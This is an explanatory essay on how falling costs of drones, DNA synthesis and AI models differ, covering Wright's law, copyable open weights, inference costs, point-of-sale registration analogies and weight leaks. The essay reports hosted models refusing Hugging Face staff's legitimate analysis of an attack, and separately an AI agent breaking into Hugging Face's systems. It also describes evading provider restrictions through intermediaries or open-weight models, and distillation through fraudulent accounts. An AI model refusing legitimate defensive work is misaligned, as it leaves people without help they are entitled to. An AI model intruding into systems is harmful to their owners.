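# How copyable AI weights and a rising frontier differ from hardware that gets cheaper

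## What gets cheaper with drones, DNA synthesis and AI

Dual-use technologies are tools that people can use for peaceful or harmful purposes. A small drone can inspect a roof or drop a grenade. Laboratories use custom-made DNA to develop vaccines, but someone could also use it to build a pathogen. Artificial intelligence (AI) models that find flaws in software help both the people defending a network and those trying to break into it. Security analysts often discuss these technologies together, as Heim, Lushenko and colleagues did in *Synthetic Biology, Drones, and AI* (2026), a War on the Rocks podcast episode.

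Drones and synthetic DNA became cheap before AI did, so their history is a starting point for reasoning about AI. When the price of a tool falls, more people can afford it, and a few of them will mean harm. Price trends may then suggest how soon a danger will spread, and the firms that sell the tool may be able to check who is buying it. Applying these inferences to AI assumes that "getting cheaper" means much the same thing in each case, and whether it does depends on what exactly falls in price.

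### Wright's law

A hardware cost curve shows how the price of a piece of equipment, or of what it produces, falls over time or as more units are made. The best-known pattern in these curves is Wright's law, which the aerospace engineer Theodore Wright found in airplane production in 1936. Under this law, unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production (the total made so far) doubles. Each doubling takes twice as many new units as the one before.

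If the first unit costs c₁, the unit that brings cumulative production to z costs c₁ × z^(−α), where α measures how fast the technology improves with experience. *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017), a paper that applies portfolio theory to such technologies, defines the two figures that people usually quote. The progress ratio, 2^(−α), is the share of the cost that remains after cumulative production doubles, and the learning rate, 1 − 2^(−α), is the share by which it falls. A learning rate of 20% corresponds to an α of about 0.32.

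Suppose the first drone off a production line costs $1,000 and the learning rate is 20%. After ten doublings, the maker has built 1,024 drones, and the latest costs about $107 (0.8^10 ≈ 0.107). A buyer who wants another 1,024 still has to pay for each one. The cost per drone falls to about $86 by the end of the new batch, but the whole batch costs roughly $97,000.

Solar panels are the standard real-world example. Max Roser, in Our World in Data's *Learning curves* (2023), reports that their price fell from $106 per watt in 1976 to $0.38 in 2019, while installed capacity doubled about 21 times. He gives the learning rate as 20% per doubling, an average over several studies. His endpoints imply about 24%, though a footnote derives 19.3% from them through an arithmetic error. At 20%, the 1976 price would have fallen only to about $1 per watt by 2019, more than two and a half times the actual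 price. Small errors in the learning rate compound, so a forecast over many doublings is unreliable even where the law holds.

This pattern often does not hold. Roser points out that bicycles, refrigerators and coal power plants have not become exponentially cheaper with output. Cause is also hard to establish, since low prices raise demand just as high output lowers prices. Roser cites a study of the Second World War by François Lafond, Diana Greenwald and Doyne Farmer, who chose the period because the war, not price, drove demand for weapons. Prices fell quickly as production experience grew, and the decline slowed again after the war.

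Many published curves plot price against time rather than output. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, also measures progress against time. Lafond, Bailey, Bakker and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, showed that the two methods usually give similar forecasts because cumulative production tends to grow exponentially at a steady rate, which makes time a close proxy for it. A steady line on a price chart is therefore little help in predicting what would happen if demand stopped growing.

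### Drones

Launch prices are the readily available figures for consumer drones. The Chinese manufacturer DJI introduced its Phantom at $679 in January 2013, the Spark at $499 in May 2017, the Mavic Mini at $399 in October 2019 and the Neo at $199 in September 2024. That is a fall of about 70% in under twelve years, not adjusted for inflation.

These are four different aircraft, however, so the figures do not form a cost curve. The original Phantom had no built-in camera, so buyers attached their own. The Neo has one but is a far smaller machine. A cost curve would hold flight time, payload and range constant and plot price against the number of drones built. There is some reason to expect steady declines, because drones contain batteries and computer chips, and Roser counts batteries and computers among the technologies that follow Wright's law. But evidence about the parts does not give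 a learning rate for the whole machine.

### DNA synthesis

DNA synthesis has a longer and better price record. DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical units, called bases, whose order carries genetic information. Synthesis means building a chain with its bases in the order a customer specifies. Suppliers quote a price per base, or per base pair for double-stranded DNA. The usual method is to make short single strands, called oligos, and join them into gene-length pieces.

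Robert Carlson, who has tracked the industry since 2000, built his series by phoning laboratories and companies and searching the technical literature. The table below shows selected years from his published data (Carlson, 2022), in US dollars per base.

| Year | Short oligos | Gene-length DNA |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 0.15 | 4.00 |
| 2006 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 2009 | 0.08 | 0.39 |
| 2012 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
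| 2014 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| 2017 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Gene-length DNA became 200 times cheaper in fourteen years, halving in price about every 22 months, while oligos became only three times cheaper. Prices also fell unevenly. Early in 2014 Carlson wrote on his blog, synthesis (2014), that prices "have stopped falling precipitously". He was right about oligos. Rent, insurance and labour had come to cost more than the chemicals, and he doubted that oligos would get much cheaper until someone replaced either the human labour or the industry's chemistry. But his later figures show that gene prices fell sevenfold within the next three years. A change of method probably explains much of that drop. Producers had built most genes from oligos made in relatively large volumes on columns, and they can now use oligos made in tiny volumes on arrays. Carlson's later update, synthesis (2025), gives a claimed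 price for array oligos of between $0.00001 and $0.001 per base, with the warning that reliable data are hard to find.

List prices since 2020 look much flatter. Twist Bioscience, a large American supplier, charged $0.09 per base pair for sequence-verified genes of 300 to 1,800 base pairs in a 2020 prospectus, reproduced in CapEdge's *Synthetic biology products*. Its current price page, *Gene Synthesis*, lists the same price for those genes and $0.07 for unverified fragments. BioBricks' *The research synthesis price index* (2026), from a little-known publisher, found four suppliers advertising between $0.07 and $0.15 in August 2026. All of these prices are higher than Carlson's $0.02 for 2017, but his table does not identify the product behind each figure, so combining it with the newer list prices would show an increase that may never have happened. It is safer to conclude only that Twist's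 price for one standard product has not changed in about six years, apart from inflation.

Long and difficult sequences are still getting cheaper. In December 2024 the Californian firm Elegen quoted $7,500 for a sequence of 12,000 base pairs, or about $0.63 per base pair. In March 2025 it announced a 25% cut, with prices from $0.15 per base pair, and by January 2026 Elegen (2026) was advertising prices from $0.07.

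Carlson attributes the DNA synthesis industry's poor finances to demand that does not grow with demand for the final product. Once a biologist has settled on a final sequence, one copy of the DNA is in principle enough to produce billions of objects, because cells can multiply it. Many suppliers went bankrupt after selling below cost, which also made prices a poor guide to cost. Carlson expects prices to rise from time to time as survivors stop taking losses or face fewer rivals.

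Benchtop synthesizers, which let a laboratory make DNA on its own premises, are a separate market. *Benchtop DNA Synthesis Devices* (Carter, Yassif and Isaac, 2023), a report for the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, lists models dating back to 1993. The older machines make DNA strands of up to about 200 bases and need skilled operators and hazardous chemicals. Newer ones build DNA with enzymes in water, which makes them easier to run, but they are not cheap. *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* (2024), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, gives prices of $292,000 for DNA Script's SYNTAX STX-200, which makes strands of up to 120 bases, and $418,700 for Telesis Bio's BioXP 9600, which joins ready-made pieces. These prices are from a single date, so we can't infer a rate of decline from them. Forecasters whom IFP consulted predicted that the cheapest machine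 able to make 5,000 base pairs would cost $190,000 in 2030, with a middle range of $112,000 to $298,000, and that only about 54 such machines would be sold worldwide.

Benchtop machines have also developed more slowly than some expected. Carter and colleagues reported that Telesis planned to start combining synthesis and assembly in one device in 2023, but in December 2024 IFP still described synthesis on that device as a plan. Most of the experts Carter and colleagues interviewed expected the machines to serve mainly well-funded laboratories for the foreseeable future.

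The price per base covers only the DNA itself. Carlson noted in 2014 that most of the expense of engineering an organism lies in putting the new sequence into a host and testing the result. Similarly, Carter and colleagues write that turning DNA into a working pathogen usually takes laboratory equipment and expertise specific to the organism, and that benchtop machines are unlikely to make this step easier.

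### Training, copying and running an AI model

These AI systems consist mainly of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that applies them to what the user types in. The weights hold what the model has learned. Developers produce them through training, in which computers process enormous amounts of data and gradually adjust the numbers to improve the outputs. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a paper on the release of advanced models, describes training as very resource-intensive. Running the finished model to get an answer is called inference, and it does not change the weights.

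A developer can offer a model to the public in two main ways. With a hosted model, the weights stay on the provider's computers and customers send requests over the internet, so the provider can monitor use, change the model or withdraw it. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone with enough computing hardware can run the model privately. Similarly, a customer can order DNA from a company that sees the sequence, or print it on an older benchtop machine whose manufacturer does not see it.

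Open weights differ from open source in the traditional sense. Özcan and colleagues explain that many releases leave out the training data or the full code, so a user can run and modify the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. Modifying it usually means fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on new data that costs far less than the original training.

The costs of training, copying and inference are easy to confuse. Training is a large expense that the developer pays before anyone can use the model. Copying duplicates the finished file. Inference costs money every time, because each answer uses chips and electricity.

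Suppose that training a model costs $50 million and producing each answer costs a tenth of a cent. A developer who trains the model and serves a billion answers spends $51 million. Someone who downloads the published weights and generates a million answers spends about $1,000, plus the cost of the download. The second person avoids the training cost but still pays for each answer. The cost of inference is therefore the closest counterpart to the unit cost in Wright's law, because another answer needs more computing, much as another drone needs another battery.

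A claim that AI has become cheaper could refer to any of these costs, and the consequences differ. Cheaper training lets more organisations build a model of a given ability. Cheaper inference lets each user run a model more often or at larger scale. Free copying lets more people hold a model that somebody else paid to train. The price a provider charges for a hosted model is separate from these costs, since it may include a profit and a contribution to training costs, or may be below cost, as DNA prices often were.

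### Four claimed differences

People who doubt that drones or DNA synthesis can serve as a guide to AI usually rely on one or more of these claims:

1. Anyone who holds a model's weights can copy them at almost no cost, whereas each further drone or order of DNA costs money to make.
2. Once a developer has published weights, nobody can recall them, that is, take back, disable or repair every copy.
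3. A single model has many uses, so the ability that helps an attacker may be hard to separate from the abilities that everyone else wants.
4. The frontier, meaning the best performance that any developer has reached so far, keeps rising while the price of any fixed level of capability falls.

Even if all four are true, a particular lesson from the older technologies may still hold, depending on the facts it rests on. For instance, the expectation that lower prices will bring in more users rests on different facts from the expectation that sellers can screen their customers. For DNA, screening depends on a small number of companies filling nearly all the orders.

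## How to test whether a lesson from an earlier technology applies to AI

A rule that worked for drones or DNA synthesis will work for AI only if the reason it worked is still present. Four steps bring that reason into view:

1. State the lesson as a claim about cause and effect. "Regulate AI the way we regulate drones" is too vague to test. "If shops record their customers' names, police can trace a weapon to its buyer" is not.
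2. Name the control point, meaning the stage at which the rule acts. It may be making the product, supplying its inputs, selling it or using it.
3. Name the property of the technology that makes control at that point work.
4. Check whether AI has that property. The answer may differ between open-weight and hosted models.

Some lessons are forecasts rather than rules, such as that lower prices will bring in more users. These have no control point, so the second step doesn't apply, and the third step is to identify which property produces the predicted effect.

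A lesson from an earlier technology can be tested by checking whether AI shares the features the lesson relies on, but arguments about analogies more often list similarities and differences. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Critics of such lessons object that nuclear weapons are one narrow class of military technology while AI has uses across the economy, and that AI is digital and hard to detect. Both objections are true, but how much they matter depends on the lesson. The lesson that inspectors can verify an agreement by tracking nuclear material relies on the material being physical and detectable, so AI's digital nature counts heavily against it. Hatz also reports an argument by the philosopher Toby Ord, based on Soviet spies getting secrets out of the Manhattan Project, the American programme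 that built the first atomic bombs, despite its tight security. Ord concludes that a leading AI developer could not rely on secrecy to keep rivals far behind while it worked on safety. AI's digital nature does not weaken this lesson, which depends on people being able to carry ideas out of a building.

Similarities need the same scrutiny. Drones, synthetic DNA and AI are all dual-use, but being dual-use is never the reason a control works, so this similarity cannot show that a control will carry over to AI.

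The test applies only to claims that a policy or an effect will carry over. Hatz found that writers also use the nuclear analogy to borrow concepts, warn against failed approaches and make ambitious proposals thinkable, none of which requires a close match between nuclear technology and AI. She adds that learning why a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI is useful in itself.

### Registering drones at the point of sale

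In 2015 an American government task force considered how to register small drones. Its working papers, which the privacy group EPIC (2016) obtained under freedom-of-information law, include a preliminary finding that registration at the point of sale offered the best chance of compliance, and therefore of tracing a drone to its original owner. According to the papers, this would miss later transfers, such as a drone given as a Christmas present, so new owners would have to register separately before flying.

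The task force eventually recommended registration before takeoff instead of at the point of sale, DroneLife reported. In December 2015 the Federal Aviation Administration set up online registration for owners of drones weighing between 250 grams and about 25 kilograms, according to a law firm's alert, *FAA Publishes Interim Final Rule on UAS Registration, Seeks Public Comment* (2015). Point-of-sale registration is still the more useful version to test, even though the task force rejected it, because it clearly depends on the seller.

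The causal claim is that if shops record who buys each drone, police who recover one after an attack can trace it to the buyer, and the risk of being traced will deter some attackers. The sale is the control point, and it works because of three properties. People cannot duplicate a drone they have, so they must get another from somebody. Each drone can carry a serial number that ties it to a single sale. An attack usually leaves the drone, or pieces of it, behind.

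Even drones only partly have these properties, since hobbyists can build their own. The record of the sale matters too. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report on how criminals and hostile states might use AI, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) describe a hypothetical attack in which a bomb hidden in a cleaning robot kills a finance minister in Berlin. Investigators trace the robot to an office supply shop in Potsdam but no further, because the buyer paid cash. Registration would supply the missing record, but it would have to cover many shops. Brundage and colleagues put DJI's share of the consumer drone market at about 70%, and noted that the businesses selling drones were far more scattered.

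Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights and asks everyone who downloads them for a name. If 1,000 people register drones, resale can change who holds the drones but not how many there are. People who download weights can pass on copies and keep the original, so the register soon becomes a poor guide to who has the model. The copies are identical and have no serial numbers. The developer could give each person a slightly different version, but every further copy would carry the same mark and lead back only to the first downloader. An attack doesn't leave the weights behind either, since the victim of a fraudulent email has only the email, not the model that wrote it.

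The lesson therefore fails at the fourth step when applied to a downloaded file. We can still state the causal claim, and the download page is a possible control point, but the file has none of the three properties that make registration useful. Brundage and colleagues likewise judged that control at the point of sale is much more feasible for hardware than for software.

The comparison holds much better for a hosted model, because users never receive a copy and must return to the provider for every answer. Opening an account replaces the sale, and the provider's logs replace the serial number. In one respect this is stronger than registering drones, because the provider can see every request, while a shop sees its customer only once.

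Tracing misuse through a provider's logs can also fail. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), a paper on when developers should release weights, lists buying access through intermediaries as one way around a restriction. The provider then knows the intermediary but perhaps not the user. Investigators who have only a fraudulent email may also be unable to tell which provider's logs to request.

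Registration also doesn't stop people who can get what they need elsewhere. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts a large online library of models. Commey recounts that the company's staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial hosted models, which refused requests containing real attack commands. So the staff finished the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model they ran themselves. An attacker turned away by a provider could also switch to an open-weight model, if one was good enough for the task.

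A model can also move from hosted to downloadable. The Chinese developer Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, offered it as a hosted model the same day, and published the weights on 27 July. A register of account holders could in principle have covered every customer for those eleven days, but afterwards only the people who kept using a hosted version.

A lesson that fails the test rules out one mechanism, but others may still work. Moonshot's guidance, which Commey cites, recommends at least 64 accelerators (specialised AI chips) to run Kimi K3. Someone who rents those chips is again the customer of a supplier, which could ask who they are. Brundage and colleagues noted that cloud companies may enforce terms forbidding malicious use of their hardware, as long as they can recognise such use. Here control comes from supplying an input, so the property to look for is that users cannot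 easily do without the supplier.

### How writers choose their comparison

Most writers choose a precedent without running a test like this, and their choice affects what they notice. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), a paper on AI regulation, describes an "analogy trap" in which policymakers fit AI into a familiar legal category. Policymakers who treat AI as a product tend to ask who is liable for defects, while those who treat it as an intermediary, like a social media platform, tend to focus on the rules for platforms. Each category captures some of what AI does and obscures the rest, and dual-use precedents have the same effect.

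Metz's 2018 New York Times article on the report by Brundage and colleagues, *Why AI getting cheaper is good as well as bad news*, opens with a new $2,499 drone from the start-up Skydio that could follow a person on its own. The example shows how ordinary parts can give many people an alarming ability. But the price was for the machine, and the open-source software that Metz lists among its building blocks was already free to copy. The example also draws attention away from harms that involve no machine. Paul Scharre, who co-wrote the report, told Metz that drones had "captured the imagination" but that less tangible uses of AI were harder to anticipate. The report covers hacking and political manipulation as well as physical attacks, and it recommends borrowing methods from computer security.

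Burtell and Woodside (2023) write in *Artificial Influence*, a paper on AI and persuasion, that a thief who steals a model's weights can spread them across the internet, whereas nobody can copy stolen centrifuges, uranium ore or drugs. A single security failure could therefore supply users around the world. Their comparison is a little unfair to the nuclear case, though, because it sets AI's information against nuclear equipment. Soviet spies obtained nuclear information too, but the Soviet Union still had to build the plants and produce the material. Similarly, anyone who has a model's weights can copy them, but still needs hardware to run them. How much protection this gives depends on the model. Burtell and Woodside put the cost of renting enough chips to run an open model the size of GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, at less than $20 an hour, so the need for hardware gives little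 protection at that size.

Cryptography, the encoding of messages so that outsiders cannot read them, is a closer match for AI in how easily it can be copied, because an encryption program, like a set of AI weights, is a file. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) describes how the United States classed strong encryption products as munitions and restricted their export, then largely removed the restrictions in the years after 1996. He judges that the controls very likely limited the global spread of strong encryption, but that motivated users still obtained it, and they may have been the people security agencies worried about most. American software companies probably lost sales, and the weakened versions made for export left security flaws that researchers were still finding in 2023. Controls on a copyable product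 can therefore burden ordinary users more than determined ones.

Encryption mostly protects people, and a 1996 National Academies report concluded that the advantages of its wider use outweighed the disadvantages. The failure of controls on encryption is therefore a poor guide to how much damage would follow if a model that was good at attacks became just as widespread. Encryption also came to run on ordinary personal computers, while Kimi K3 needs a small data centre to run.

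Commey returns to drones but uses the analogy only to examine who gains access to a capability. In Ukraine, cheap drones let more people carry out reconnaissance and precise strikes. The early advantage faded once both sides had them, and cheap attacks forced defenders into expensive countermeasures. Commey applies three ideas from this to AI. Restricting access can preserve a gap between well-resourced groups and everyone else. Closing that gap can still raise the total risk, because it puts more capability in circulation. And access is useful only with other resources, such as computing power, data and skilled people. He builds these ideas into a mathematical model of the benefits and drawbacks of releasing weights.

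Commey does not extend the drone analogy further, because weights are non-rival (one person's use leaves no less for anyone else), copyable worldwide and hard to recall, whereas drones require production, logistics, operators and maintenance. His comparison is the most careful of them because it specifies which part of the drone story is meant to apply to AI. But the contrast with drones is stronger for the weights file than for a working system. Commey himself says that a model also needs hardware and people, and two users cannot run it on the same chip at full speed.

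### Two common errors

One error is to infer from a single precedent how often something happens across a whole class of cases. Vermeer examined four technologies and found four different outcomes. Dozens of countries could have acquired nuclear weapons, but only ten did. The Internet flourished under largely private governance, which somewhat weakened governments' ability to protect their own interests. Export controls on encryption failed to achieve most of their aims. Scientists around the world voluntarily paused certain genetic engineering experiments in the 1970s, but in 2018 a Chinese researcher announced the birth of gene-edited babies in defiance of his country's regulations.

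The nuclear case alone would lead us to expect control to succeed, while encryption alone would suggest the opposite. We can't get a success rate by counting all four cases either, because they are not a representative sample. Vermeer chose them mainly because influential people were already proposing to copy their governance, and partly because they differ from one another. Outcomes can also differ within one technology. Hatz describes how the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under international control, while the later Non-Proliferation Treaty was a relative success. One explanation she reports is that by then the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop further spread. That explanation is more useful for thinking about AI than a tally of one failure and one success, because we can check whether the same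 condition holds.

The other error is to choose the precedent after reaching the conclusion. Vermeer observes that people already use answers to the question "What is AI like?" to justify proposals. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has suggested an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, and calls to halt some AI research echo the earlier pauses in genetic engineering. An opponent of both could just as easily cite the Internet. These people may all be right, but a precedent adds no support if they would have picked another precedent to defend a different policy.

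A partial safeguard is to write down the property from the third step before looking for precedents, then include every technology that has it, whether or not the rule succeeded there. For registration at the point of sale, the main property is that buyers cannot duplicate what they bought. Guns, drones and the ingredients of explosives have this property, and encryption software does not. Synthetic DNA has it only in part, because cells can copy a purchased sequence. A downloaded model lacks it, whichever policy the person classifying it prefers.

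## What it costs to copy a model and to run it

A model's weights are non-rival because they are a file, which one person can use without leaving less for anyone else. If F is the one-time cost of training the model, n the number of copies and c the cost of making one more copy, the average cost of a copy is

F/n + c

The formula also fits a drone, where F is the cost of designing it and equipping the factory, and c is the cost of parts and labour for each additional drone. The figures below are invented and assume that F is $10 million and c is $200 for the drone, and that F is $50 million and c is $10 for the model.

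| Copies made | Average cost per drone | Average cost per copy of the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $10,200 | $50,010 |
| 1 million | $210 | $60 |
| 100 million | $200.10 | $10.50 |

As the number of copies n grows, each copy's share of the fixed cost F shrinks towards zero, and the average cost approaches c, the cost of making one more copy. For the weights, c is small from the first copy, whereas the drone maker can get its average cost below $200 only by producing each unit more cheaply, the gradual improvement that Wright's law describes.

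The average doesn't show who pays which costs. A drone buyer normally pays c and a share of F, while someone who downloads published weights pays only c.

A drone's design is also a file that people can copy as freely as a model's weights, but they need new parts for every drone they build. To run the weights, they need a computer, which they may already own or can rent by the hour. The size of the computer depends on the model.

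### Copying and running Kimi K3

Moonshot AI's announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. Moonshot stores them in a format called MXFP4, which uses 4 bits, or half a byte, for each parameter, so the weights should take up about 1.4 terabytes (TB). The actual file is a little larger, at 1.56 TB according to Willison's blog post *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). The format adds a scaling factor for each block of parameters, and the model has other components, including one that processes images.

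Downloading 1.4 TB takes about three hours over a one-gigabit-per-second line, and the actual file takes about three and a half. The file fits on an ordinary 2-TB disk. Hyperstack, a company that rents out accelerators, tried the weights on its own machines the day after Moonshot published them. Its *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026) reports that the company downloaded four full copies at once in about 32 minutes. At Hyperstack's rate of $64 an hour for the whole cluster, the download cost about $34, or less than $9 a copy, including the charge for 32 accelerators that sat idle during it.

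Running the model takes far more equipment, because the accelerators have to hold the weights in their own fast memory. Accelerators commonly have 80 gigabytes (GB) of memory, so 1.4 TB of weights would need eighteen of them. The actual file needs twenty, and they would have little room left for the user's text and the calculations.

K3's design reduces the calculation needed to run it, but not the memory. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so much of it is divided into sub-networks called experts, and only a few of them process each token (a word or part of a word). According to Moonshot AI's model card, K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts at a time, so about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters are active for any one token. All the experts have to stay in memory because the next token may need different ones.

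The practical minimum depends on the chips. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the team behind vLLM, a widely used program for running models, reports that K3 barely fits on a single server with eight of NVIDIA's B300 accelerators and needs at least sixteen of the smaller B200s. Hyperstack used 32 older H100s with 80 GB each. Twenty would have held the file, but the software had to divide the model evenly, which worked only with powers of two up to 32, and sixteen cards had too little memory. Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators for serving the model efficiently, but a single user needs fewer.

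Many individuals could afford to run a private copy of K3 for an afternoon at $64 an hour, though that figure comes from a vendor's single test and applies to spare capacity that the vendor can take back. But it is poor value for one person. Moonshot's hosted service charges $15 per million output tokens, so $64 buys about 4.3 million. Someone renting the cluster would have to generate nearly 1,200 tokens per second to match that, and the fastest speed vLLM reports for a single user is 370 tokens per second, on sixteen newer accelerators. A person who rents a private copy leaves most of its capacity unused, whereas a host can use that capacity to serve many customers at once.

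The early market for K3 also suggests that a model can be free to copy but still cost money to use. Willison found seven companies already offering K3 through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different hosts. Most charged the same as Moonshot, although none of them had paid to train it. Their prices may cover more than the cost of running K3, because the licence requires any hosting business with more than $20 million in annual revenue to make a separate agreement with Moonshot, which may involve a fee. But running the model was clearly expensive. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that running K3 once through the tests in a well-known index of model performance cost $2,437. The newsletter *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* reports that Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions before it released the weights, because it was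 short of computing power.

### Models that fit on one machine

Many models are much smaller. In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two models under the name gpt-oss. The larger, with about 117 billion parameters, runs on one 80-GB accelerator. The smaller needs only 16 GB of memory, which many laptops have. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, lists the smaller model at 22 billion parameters, or about 11 GB at 4 bits per parameter. Gomes (2026) notes in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio let people run compressed models on their own computers, where no cloud company can monitor their use.

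*K2-Horizon* (2026) introduces an open model with 375 billion parameters, which puts it between these models and K3 in size. On one test of software tool use, the model came close to two of the closed models in the comparison and beat a third. The table shows what each model would need if its weights took exactly 4 bits per parameter, with no allowance for working memory.

| Model | Parameters | Size of weights | 80-GB accelerators |
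|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, smaller | 22 billion | 11 GB | 1 |
| gpt-oss, larger | 117 billion | 59 GB | 1 |
| K2-Horizon | 375 billion | 188 GB | 3 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 18 |

The protection that the hardware requirement gives therefore depends on what small models can do. Puri examined this for models with fewer than 30 billion parameters in *Small models, big threats* (January 2026). He averaged the scores of more than 5,000 open models on six tests from a public leaderboard, then tracked how large a model had to be to reach a given average. The size needed to score 35% fell about tenfold in a year.

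Puri also estimated the computing power needed for several kinds of attack, including disinformation, targeted fraudulent emails, cloned voices and faked images. He started from real cases, broke each into the texts, images and recordings an attacker would have to generate, and measured the computation this took on a V100, an accelerator that NVIDIA launched in 2017. Because the length and quality of the material were uncertain, he ran the estimate many times with different values. Ten V100s were enough for even the highest estimate in every campaign he studied, and he found that a buyer could get all ten on eBay for a few thousand dollars.

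The study shows that hardware would not stop such campaigns, but not that they would work. Puri acknowledges that nobody has fully proved that models of this size are good enough, and that developers may have tuned some models to score well on tests without making them more useful. His leaderboard data may also be older than the paper. The best score on the leaderboard was only 52%, and the newest Llama models he names came out in December 2024.

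The latest estimate of how soon frontier performance reaches consumer hardware appears to be Epoch's, from August 2025. Epoch found that a single NVIDIA RTX 5090, a high-end gaming card that cost less than $2,500, could run models that matched the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the real delay might be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to optimise small open models for particular tests.

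That estimate is now more than a year old, and the best open models have since grown far too large for a gaming card. An RTX 5090 has 32 GB of memory, so it would take 49 of them to hold K3. Epoch AI has more recently found that open models have trailed the closed frontier by about four months on average since January 2026. That figure covers models of any size, so someone who applied it to home computers would expect capabilities sooner than they will arrive.

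Larger models also still tend to perform better. *JFinBench* (2026), a test based on Japanese financial certification exams, found a strong correlation (0.82) between the parameter counts of nine open models and their scores. Exams test stored knowledge, so size may matter more there than on other tasks. Even on this test, one DeepSeek model beat three others with about twice as many parameters.

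### Does heavy inference make weights less valuable?

Many recent models reason at length before they answer, which improves the result but uses more computing power per answer. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that this could make both stolen and open weights less valuable. He considers a future in which developers stop increasing the computing power used for training and improve their models by using more for each answer. Someone who obtained the weights would still avoid the cost of training, but that cost would no longer be growing, and they would have to pay for the extra computing power each answer needs.

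In the average-cost formula, n can also stand for the number of answers instead of copies, and c for the cost of one more answer. Heavy inference then moves cost from F, which a thief avoids, to c, which the thief has to pay. Ord's rule of thumb is that ten times more inference improves a model about as much as five times more training.

The model in the earlier example cost $50 million to train and a tenth of a cent per answer to run. By Ord's rule, a developer could get similar performance from a $2 million training run by spending 100 times as much on inference, or 10 cents an answer. A thief who stole the first model could generate 50 billion answers before the running costs equaled the training cost avoided, compared with only 20 million answers for the second. Ord adds that the value of skipping the training run for a model of fixed ability was falling about fourfold a year.

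The argument holds only if training has levelled off, but open models have kept growing. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, had 671 billion parameters, about a quarter as many as K3. K3 also reasons before every answer, so its F and c are both large. Having the weights of such a model still saves a great deal of training.

Even if Ord's assumption held, renting would weaken the barrier, because a thief has to pay for inference but doesn't have to buy a data centre. Ten hours on Hyperstack's cluster would cost $640. But Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the supply of computing power, so large blocks of accelerators may be hard to rent. Gomes cites a finding that only 30 countries host public cloud centres with suitable chips. Customers elsewhere can rent from abroad, but then they depend on a foreign company. A thief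 who rents also has to put the stolen file on somebody else's machines.

Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, can avoid some of the inference cost. A developer can pay for a large model's long, careful answers once, then train a smaller model to produce similar ones. Ord describes a version of this method in AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program. The program searched many moves ahead, which took thousands of calls to its model for each move, and then trained the model to predict the results of that search directly. Repeating the process made the model steadily stronger. Ord treats this as a separate scenario, in which the extra inference happens during training and users don't have to pay for it.

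In January 2025 DeepSeek also released a distilled version of R1 with 33 billion parameters, about a twentieth of R1's size. In Epoch's data, it scored 62% on a set of graduate-level science questions, the same as OpenAI's o1-mini, a closed model from four months earlier. By May a distilled model with 8 billion parameters had reached 61%. At 4 bits per parameter, it would take up about 4 GB, so a laptop could hold it. Epoch's warning about small models and tests applies here too. Distilled models may also still write out long reasoning, but each token costs much less to produce.

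Ord's argument is weakest for tasks that need only a few runs. At 10 cents an answer, a thousand answers cost $100, a tiny fraction of the $2 million saved on training. Ord points out that users can choose how much inference to spend on each task, and might spend 1,000 times the usual amount on a single hard problem. Someone looking for one serious flaw in one piece of software could do that. But existing techniques often stop helping beyond a certain point, so unlimited inference can't turn a weak model into a strong one.

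The cost of inference is an obstacle mainly for people who need very large numbers of answers from the most demanding models, such as a company that wants to serve millions of customers with a stolen model. Someone sending fraudulent emails in bulk also needs many answers, but a small model may be good enough. The obstacle is also shrinking over time, because inference at a given level of performance is getting cheaper.

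### Copies the developer did not intend

A developer that keeps its weights private can still lose control of them. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began sending the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, somebody posted them online for anyone to download. An intruder could also copy weights from a developer's servers. A developer may not notice that its weights have leaked, because it still has the original, whereas a thousand drones taken from a warehouse would be missing.

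A stolen copy of a model works exactly like the original, but the size of the largest files gives some protection against theft. If a developer limited outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second, copying out a file as large as K3's would take two weeks, which would give security staff time to notice. The smaller gpt-oss model would take about two and a half hours.

Distillation needs no break-in, because an ordinary customer of a hosted model receives its outputs. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models by using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with them. It attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

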